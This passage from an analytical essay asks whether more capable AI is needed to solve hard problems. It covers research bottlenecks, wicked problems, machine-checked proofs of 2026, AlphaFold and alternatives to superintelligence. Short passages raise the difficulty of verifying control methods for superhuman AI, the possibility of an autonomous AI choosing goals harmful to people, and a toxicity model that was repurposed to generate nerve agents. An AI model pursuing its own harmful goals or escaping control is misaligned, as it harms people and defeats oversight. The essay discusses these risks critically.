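Infinite ability at a third of the work therefore makes research only a little more than twice as fast. The result changes greatly if AI also takes over tasks that people do now.

| Tasks that AI does perfectly | Greatest speed-up in the model |
|---|---|
| half of what machines and equipment do | 1.44 times |
| everything machines and equipment do | 2.25 times |
| that, and a quarter of what researchers do | 4 times |
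| that, and half of what researchers do | 9 times |
| that, and 90% of what researchers do | 225 times |

Every row except the top one is generous, because those rows rest on the assumption that AI could replace microscopes and particle colliders. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects the largest gains in subjects that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software, and much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics.

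The figures depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones takes his value for this from an earlier study of hundreds of research fields, which compared teams of people, not people and machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy millions of times faster. This is good evidence that bottlenecks are common. But the model assumes a fixed list of tasks, and a very good idea can remove a task from the list. For example, biologists who trust a predicted protein shape can skip months of laboratory work.

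A more radical view is that intelligence itself has a ceiling. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who conjectures that becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder. Once it is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing hardly changes it. He accepts that even smart people haven't quite reached that point. Chollet's idea is hard to test without a much more intelligent mind for comparison, but the dispute between Kelly and Amodei doesn't depend on whether he is right.

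### Problems whose solution people dispute

An answer can settle a problem only if people agree on what would count as solving it. In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber argued that public policy problems seldom meet this condition. They called such problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky, and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or winning at chess, where the rules make clear when someone has succeeded. People have no equally clear way to tell when a city has solved poverty.

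Rittel and Webber listed ten features of wicked problems, several of which would remain however intelligent people became. People can't define such a problem without favouring a kind of solution. For example, someone who thinks poverty comes from a lack of skills will want schools, while someone who blames a weak regional economy will want investment. Solutions can be better or worse but not true or false, and people with different values rank them differently. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a city can't build a motorway to test its effects and then undo them.

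Socher ran into the question of values when he and his colleagues used AI to design taxes for a simulated economy. They told it to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has to choose between two policies:

```
                          Policy A             Policy B
equality                  0.5                  0.8
productivity              100                  60

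equality × productivity   50                   48
equality² × productivity  25                   38.4
```

Policy A ranks higher under the first rule, and policy B ranks higher under the second, which gives equality more weight. Both calculations are correct. A more intelligent system could predict each policy's effects more accurately, but those predictions would not determine how much weight equality should get.

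Rittel and Webber's point applies to some of the four problems more than others. Almost everyone agrees on what would count as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Almost everyone also wants to avoid nuclear war, though governments disagree about whether disarmament or deterrence is safer. Countries can agree on a limit for global warming and still dispute who should pay. For AI, people first have to settle whose intentions the system should follow, and an engineer can't decide that for everyone else.

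### Which cases fit premise 2

Preventing nuclear war does not fit premise 2, because the main obstacle is a lack of trust between governments, which no document could supply. Most of the climate change problem does not fit either, but developing low-emission technologies for steel, cement and aviation might, if engineers can't do it in time with their current methods.

Alzheimer's disease is the best candidate. It affects tens of millions of people, success is clearly defined, and capable researchers have worked on it for decades with limited results. But even a cure might not make a large difference to humanity's long-term prospects, so the problem may be important without being consequential in the sense that premise 2 requires. It is also unclear whether researchers need a better way to reason or a better way to observe a living brain.

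Controlling AI systems that are more capable than people is more clearly important, and more of the work consists of thinking. But far fewer people have worked on it, and for less time, so their failure so far is weak evidence that people can't solve it with present tools. And the problem becomes urgent only if somebody builds such systems.

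## Whether a problem is solved if nobody can follow the solution

The test for bottlenecks was to consider what would happen if people had a correct written answer and good reason to trust it. When a person writes the answer, others usually come to trust it by following the argument. If an AI system writes an answer that nobody can follow, people need some other reason to trust it.

### Finding, checking and understanding

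People find an answer when they produce it, check it when they get good reason to believe it is correct, and understand it when they see why it is correct. Understanding an answer usually lets them adapt it to a slightly different problem and notice when it no longer applies.

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, by a method that does not reveal its factors. The American Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903, reportedly after "three years of Sundays":

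193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Anyone can check this factorisation on paper in about an hour and still have no idea why the factors are those two numbers. People can also find an answer long before they can check it. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as was conjectured in 1742, people have had the right answer since then without being able to prove it. Sometimes people understand a problem before they can solve it. Doctors learnt in 1949 that sickle-cell disease comes from faulty haemoglobin, decades before they could cure anyone of it.

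An argument can also seem perfectly clear to its readers and be wrong, as happened with the four colour theorem.

### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of the English counties with four colours so that no two neighbouring counties shared a colour. He asked whether four would be enough for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap eleven years later.

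Kempe's plan was sound, and later mathematicians kept it. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.

1. Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours.
2. If that country has three neighbours, remove it. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Now put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free, so the whole map needs only four colours after all.
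3. The smallest five-colour map therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Kempe showed the same for four neighbours by swapping colours around, and wrongly thought he had done it for five.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed the plan in 1976. They replaced the troublesome case of five neighbours with a list of more than 1,800 larger arrangements of countries, and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that this map could not contain any of them. The largest arrangements sit inside a ring of 14 countries, which has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and the program had to deal with them all. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Haken and his helpers checked hundreds of pages of diagrams by hand to show that the list was complete. The best-known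 error that readers later found was in this part, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) objected that no person could read through the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem and confirm every step. He was willing to accept the theorem, but thought that doing so changed what mathematicians mean by a proof, because part of their evidence was now an experiment, namely running a computer and observing its output. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later reports that some of his proofs are too long to write out, and the Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko saw little logical difference between appealing to Simon and appealing to a computer.

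Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians have always relied on experience, for example when they trust a long calculation by a careful colleague. Both replies seem right about proof, but neither resolves Tymoczko's practical worry, because the Martians still need some way to tell a correct announcement by Simon from a mistaken one.

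Computers eventually checked a full proof of the four colour theorem. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues found a simpler proof, which used a computer to check 633 arrangements of regions. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, rewrote that proof for a general-purpose proof checker called Coq, including the part that people had previously done by hand. Mathematicians then no longer had to trust programs written specially for the problem. They still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough, so better checking has added little to their understanding.

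### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step in a proof follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. The proof has to be in a formal language, but in English a tiny one might look like this:

```
1   12 is divisible by 4                        already proved
2   if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even    already proved
3   12 is even                                  from 1 and 2
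```

To accept line 3, the checker only has to confirm that line 1 matches the "if" part of line 2 and that line 3 matches the "then" part. A real proof may contain millions of such steps, but the part of the checker that tests them, called the kernel, can be short enough for a specialist to read. A simple program can therefore check proofs by a far more capable author.

People still have to trust that the kernel contains no mistake, the computer has not malfunctioned, and the author has not slipped in an extra assumption. Running several independent checkers and listing every assumption makes these problems unlikely.

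It is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what people think it does. If someone had defined "even" as "smaller than 20", line 3 would still pass. A similar problem can arise in Lean, the checker that most mathematicians now use. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 is valid. An author who forgets this convention can prove something other than the intended theorem.

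*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) is a subtler case. It sets out criteria for a search for infinite speeds in fluid flow, and its Lean proofs compile with no unproven steps. But its theorems concern only sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations for fluids enter through assumptions. The paper says so openly, but someone who heard only that the proofs had passed could easily think they settled something about fluids.

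### The AI proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that they do. In its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together and reached the result in 88 hours. They sent one another 2.7 million messages, which would take a person five years to read at one a minute, day and night.

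OpenAI also released a Lean proof. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that such proofs took a great deal of work to write until very recently. In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page manuscript would have taken more than three years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the Lean version in 17 hours.

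However, the Lean proof is not a translation of the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, first show with a small example how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression wrongly:

```
faulty:    (x − 1)(x + 1)²     equals −1 when x = 0
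correct:   (x − 1)²(x + 1)     equals  1 when x = 0, as it should
```

They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model produced a valid proof from the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the proof passed might believe the original argument was right.

Bastounis and colleagues then found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the manuscript gives a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function (repeated rates of change), while the closest Lean theorem needs five. In another, both the bound and the method of proof differ. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hansen thinks it solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

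The mismatch hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians who want to know why, because the 166 pages they are studying contain arguments that no machine has checked. Some have begun to work on those arguments anyway. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites two specific sections and three appendices of the manuscript.

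OpenAI's next release was checked much less consistently. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after giving a model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

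Experts could not always check the work themselves when there was no machine check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If such a manuscript has no Lean proof either, people may have a correct answer without being able to tell that it is correct.

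The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the opposite case, because it has been checked very thoroughly but is little understood. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to a simple estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping.

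A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They relied on four findings:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.
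- Several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using a statement that others had written is a good safeguard, since Alpöge could not have tailored its definitions to his proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

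Yet Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports several reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin.

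Before awarding any of its million-dollar prizes, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, which allows time for checking, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. By late November, nobody had reported a refutation of the September Navier–Stokes theorem or the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had also claimed a harder version of the Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that no outsider had checked it.

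An unexplained proof can leave mathematicians without useful concepts. Aenugu traces group theory partly to the search for a general formula for fifth-degree equations. No such formula exists using only ordinary arithmetic and roots. A machine-checked proof that nobody could follow would have shown this, but it would not have given mathematicians groups, which they later used to study symmetry in many other subjects.

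### Fields without a proof checker

Most important problems lie outside mathematics, and no program can certify a treatment for Alzheimer's disease or a climate policy the way Lean certifies a theorem. People in those fields already rely on computations they can't follow. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know, at that time, everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of it.

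A climate model is opaque to the scientists who run it because they can't inspect its billions of steps. But it need not be mysterious to them, since they wrote its equations and can understand each one. Such understanding has limits, as quantum mechanics shows: a theory can be accurate even if people can't imagine what it describes. With a neural network, people may not understand the rules either, because nobody wrote them down.

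Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can have good reason to trust an opaque process. People can test it against known cases, check whether independent methods give the same results, and look at its track record. Most people trust a thermometer this way. But the track record has to come from cases like the new one, and a system built to go beyond what people know will often lack such a record.

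People might instead learn what the system has learnt. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept those that another program could learn from examples and that seemed rare in human play. Then they gave four of the world's best grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these ideas.

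Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and then tried new positions built on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The grandmasters therefore seem to have learnt something from a program that nobody designed to teach.

The study tested only four people on about a dozen positions per stage, which is very little evidence, and the smallest gain was about one extra position. There was no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also discarded most of the candidate ideas because the other program could not learn them. The study suggests that some machine knowledge can be taught, but it can't show how much. Chess also helped because it has a clear measure of the best move, while doctors and finance ministers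 have no such measure for their decisions.

A different danger is that people think they understand when they don't. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways this could happen to scientists who rely on AI:

- They may mistake a tool's accurate predictions for an explanation they have grasped themselves.
- They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test.
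- They may treat the tool as having no point of view, although its training data and designers gave it one.

For example, a psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model can run thousands of studies, but only on behaviour that the model can imitate. If she forgets this, she may conclude that little else about people is worth studying.

Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists can fall into these illusions, but they did not measure how often this happens. Earlier experiments make the first illusion believable. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out an explanation. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. The same exercise might help scientists who use AI, since failing to explain a result without the tool would reveal a gap in their understanding.

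### When an unexplained answer is enough

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Patients had good reason to take it in the meantime, because they could tell whether the pain went away. A modern trial gives even better reason to trust a drug that nobody can explain, because success is clear, doctors can repeat the test on many patients, a failure harms few people, and later patients resemble those in the trial.

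Repetition also limits what people can conclude. If a treatment has caused no serious harm in n independent cases, they can be about 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below:

3 ÷ n

After 300 patients the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and after a single success the formula gives no useful limit.

A method that was accurate on many past cases can still mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler program trained on the same records had learnt that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients had died less often because the hospital gave them intensive care. If doctors had used the prediction to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk. The researchers could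 see this rule in the simpler program. They decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learnt the same rule, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

Some policies can't be tested in a controlled trial. Suppose an AI system recommends cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere for fifty years. Scientists would have no untreated Earth to compare with the treated one. An explanation would partly make up for this, because it would break the recommendation into claims they could check separately. For example, they could compare the explanation's figures for reflected sunlight with measurements taken after volcanic eruptions. They would have much less to check if the system gave only the amount to spray.

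A choice between values is different again, because no trial can show which option is right. Suppose a health service can afford to give either 100 elderly patients two more years each or 10 children twenty more years each. Both options add 200 years of life. If an AI system recommends the children without giving reasons, people might defer to it as they would to a wise friend, but they trust a friend partly because they know what the friend cares about. The elderly patients could also fairly ask why the children were chosen, and telling them that the system is usually right would not answer their question.

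### What this means for premise 4

Premise 4, that more capable AI is the tool people need, is strongest when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, because people then don't have to match the system that found it. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the clearest evidence that it can supply such answers, since capable people had worked on some of the problems for generations. But none of the problems is consequential, and the results don't show that people could never have solved them without AI. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound. The proof built on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that with ten Balabans "this would have been done by the 1990s".

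Trials could test whether an Alzheimer's drug designed by an AI system works. If it did, patients would benefit even if nobody understood the drug, so the difficulty of following the system's reasoning does little to weaken premise 4.

Being unable to follow a solution is a much more serious problem when the goal is to control AI systems that surpass people. Engineers can't safely test a control method on such systems, so they would need to understand why it works or have a checked proof that it meets a formal definition of "controlled", and nobody has written a definition that experts agree on. If the method came from one of the systems it was supposed to control, they could not rely on that system's assurance that it works. More capable AI would not be enough here without better ways to check and explain its answers. Someone could support developing those first without taking a position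 on whether to build more capable AI.

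## Human limits as a reason to build more capable AI

The best-known arguments for premise 4, that more capable AI is the tool people need, cover far more than problems whose answers are easy to check. The writers who popularized the idea of AI as a remedy for human limits expected a machine that could take over almost any problem from its makers.

### The last invention

The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, opened a 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything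 again, as long as the machine was obedient enough to explain how to control it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of self-improving machines back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remarks a colleague recalled in 1958.

Premise 5, that the benefits outweigh the risks, depends mostly on Good's condition that the machine be obedient. He later seems to have lost confidence that it would be. In notes from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later published, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

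The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence, in his sense, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that a well-controlled one could protect people from other dangers, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, and he distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year, the chance over a century is:

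1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A step risk comes from making a particular change, such as building superintelligence. Bostrom thought the order of inventions mattered because people who develop superintelligence before other dangerous technologies have to survive that step first, but may then be able to use it to reduce the risks from the others. He did not conclude that they should hurry, and he spent much of the book on how hard such a machine would be to control.

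Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more hopeful in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter critical of such hopes, quotes his list of expected triumphs, including "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony" and discovering all of physics. Boudry and his co-authors would accept Altman's starting point, that people can do more than their ancestors because society as a whole is smarter than any of its members, not because their genes have changed. Altman expects AI to add to that shared ability. This explains why AI might speed up discovery, but not why people could never make these discoveries without it.

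Hassabis makes the most detailed case for using AI on particular problems. He and Manyika call AI potentially the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge. Hassabis looks for what he calls root-node problems, which open a new branch of research when solved. Protein structure was one, because biologists can use the shapes of proteins to study diseases and design drugs. He also names fusion energy, new materials and basic mathematics.

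Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem are a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. These conditions fit parts of important problems better than the whole. A chemist looking for an Alzheimer's drug can choose among an enormous number of molecules and measure how tightly each binds to a protein. It is much harder to measure whether a molecule slows the disease, because patients decline over years. A diplomat trying to prevent nuclear war can write any number of treaties, but has very few nuclear crises to learn from and no clear measure of which draft is best.

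Hassabis also thinks that the human brain, helped by the tools people build, can learn almost anything, within limits of time, memory and information. On this view, as on Deutsch's, the main reason to want AI is speed. Hassabis expects that for roughly the next decade, scientists will supply the hypotheses and AI will make their work perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can do scientific work that people could not have done in the time available. The version that solved the problem in 2020 starts with the sequence of amino acids in a protein and searches databases for similar sequences in other species. These contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose that two distant positions carry these electric charges:

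```
              position 14    position 87
human         positive       negative
mouse         positive       negative
zebrafish     negative       positive
yeast         negative       positive
```

Opposite charges attract, so if the two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one would weaken the fit unless the other changed too. A pattern like this therefore suggests that they are neighbours. A real protein has hundreds of positions and far messier patterns. AlphaFold's neural network estimates how every pair of positions is related, uses those estimates to place the amino acids in space, and then feeds the result back in to improve it. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

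Hassabis says that about 150,000 protein structures were known, just about enough for AlphaFold to learn from. AlphaFold's main test was a competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its typical error in placing the backbone of the protein chain was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large.

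Google DeepMind then predicted structures for about 200 million proteins within a year. Experiments had covered about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. The laboratory time saved is a less useful measure. If each structure had taken a doctoral student four years, all of them would have taken 800 million years of student time, but that figure exaggerates the benefit because nobody needs most of those structures individually.

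That still leaves large gaps, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Hassabis points out that AlphaFold 2 essentially gave a static picture, whereas proteins move and interact. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, models pairs of molecules. He hopes to simulate a simple cell eventually, but a cell involves long chains of interactions among many molecules.

Biologists could already find many individual protein structures by experiment, so AlphaFold overcame a soft limit. But it predicted so many structures that hiring more biologists could not realistically have achieved the same result. This supports premise 4 for one problem, although AlphaFold could only predict structures.

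### Sixty-eight open problems

The language models that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 are much more general, but a list of their successes doesn't show how often they fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this. Epoch, an AI research organisation, had Thomas Bloom choose 68 important and difficult problems, all open in August 2026, from his catalogue of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Five models each had one try at every problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours per try, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean would accept.

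GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
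| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

Each successful attempt cost little, but Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the remaining problems had two to five attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Repeated attempts evidently help with some problems, but the success rate at the standard budget, two in 68, better indicates what a mathematician should expect from a single try.

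The score may understate what Astra can do, because it had to translate any solution into Lean. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. On the other hand, Astra had two advantages that researchers often lack, because Bloom had already chosen the questions and Lean could check the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents the project as a systematic study, in response to demonstrations that fall short of one.

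By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, a quarter of the list in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's October release. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because OpenAI did not work within Epoch's fixed budget.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's earlier contributions an existence proof, which means they show that such work is possible but not how common it is. People may also have been able to solve the same problems without AI. Of the 1,217 Erdős problems in Bloom's catalogue, 565 had already been solved, most of them by mathematicians working without AI.

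An earlier episode is a reason to check such claims. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had usefully found published solutions that Bloom had not known about, but it had not solved the problems itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* and SiliconANGLE together report that OpenAI did supply Lean proofs when it introduced Astra with ten results on problems it said had been stuck for at least a decade.

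### Research without a set question

Hassabis says the hardest part of science is asking the right question. He suggests training an AI system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thinks the systems of early 2026 clearly could not.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a less ambitious test, giving AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, the results fit Hassabis's view that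 carrying out research is easier for AI than judging what is worth finding.

Credit is also harder to assign outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, Claude may have saved some time, but the case is weak evidence that people needed it. Who made a discovery need not matter to the patients who benefit from it, but it does matter for testing premise 4, which concerns what people could have done without AI.

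### Alternatives

Premise 5 requires AI to work better than the other things people could try, and "more capable AI" can mean several different things. One option, as AlphaFold suggests, is to build narrow programs for particular problems. People would still choose the questions, and a program that can only predict protein shapes has no plans of its own. A supporter of general AI can reply that designing each narrow program and collecting data for it takes years, and that many problems lack a clear measure of success. The Erdős results support this reply, since Astra is a general model that also writes ordinary prose and software.

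A narrow program is less likely than a general one to pursue a harmful aim of its own, but people can still use it to cause harm. In 2022, researchers at a drug company changed a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

Some writers would rather improve human minds than build more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide ban on developing it. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition to superintelligence. The gains available today are much smaller. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could add about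 11 IQ points if scientists could read the relevant genes perfectly. A 2019 study estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the genetic predictions possible at the time. The children would also need twenty years or more to grow up, so enhancement can't help with an urgent problem unless people are willing to wait.

Building better institutions is less of an alternative to building AI than it seems, because AI can depend on them. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists set up in 1971 so that laboratories could share protein structures, and on a competition that researchers had run since 1994. If other problems are similar, the best preparation for AI may be to collect and share better data, which would also help people who work without AI.

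AI can also assist people rather than replace them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may be because mathematicians are more willing to admit using AI. But the figures suggest that most mathematicians who use it still do the main work themselves and could continue if the system made a mistake. This approach is less attractive when people don't have time to read everything that needs checking, as with the hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI released at once.

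Premise 5 is false for a particular problem if some combination of the alternatives would solve that problem in time and at less risk, even if none of them could do everything a superintelligence might do.

### Doubts about superintelligence as a remedy

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* raises a more basic doubt. The chapter, a draft for a book called *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, has not been peer reviewed and may change before publication. It begins by noting that bats, bees and chimpanzees are each clever in the way their own lives require. If intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could far exceed people on some of them and still lack the abilities a particular problem demands. People would then have to specify which abilities they need, which enthusiasts for superintelligent AI seldom do.

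One answer is to build a machine that is superior on every dimension. The draft replies that nobody knows how to build one, and that it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. That seems too pessimistic. People would only need a machine with enough of the relevant abilities, and the draft relies heavily on work about the failings of AI systems from 2024 or earlier. Systems have since solved problems that few people expected them to at the time. But the draft is still right to ask which abilities matter, since success in mathematics does not show that a system can advise a government wisely.

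The draft also argues that problems such as poverty persist because solving them would require very many people, each with short-term interests, to act differently. A solution must be effective, affordable and acceptable to all of them, and there may be no such solution. Supporters of AI can answer that better technology sometimes reduces the need for agreement, as cheap solar panels did, though this answer works best when the disagreement is about cost.

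A further difficulty is that a machine might have to choose its own intermediate goals and decide what to investigate in order to find what people have missed. The draft draws on Dennett to argue that greater intelligence requires this kind of autonomy, which would also allow the machine to choose goals that harm people. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, because it surpasses people at one task without choosing any goals. The argument is more convincing for open-ended problems, where nobody can specify the task in advance.

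Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it would follow them. Similarly, a child in charge of a team of economists might ask for lower prices without knowing that some ways of lowering them cause shortages.

The draft's last objection concerns gambling. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said in 2024 that people should go all in on AI data centres because they were never going to meet their climate goals anyway. Such a plan accepts a harm now for the chance of a rescue later. It pays on average only if:

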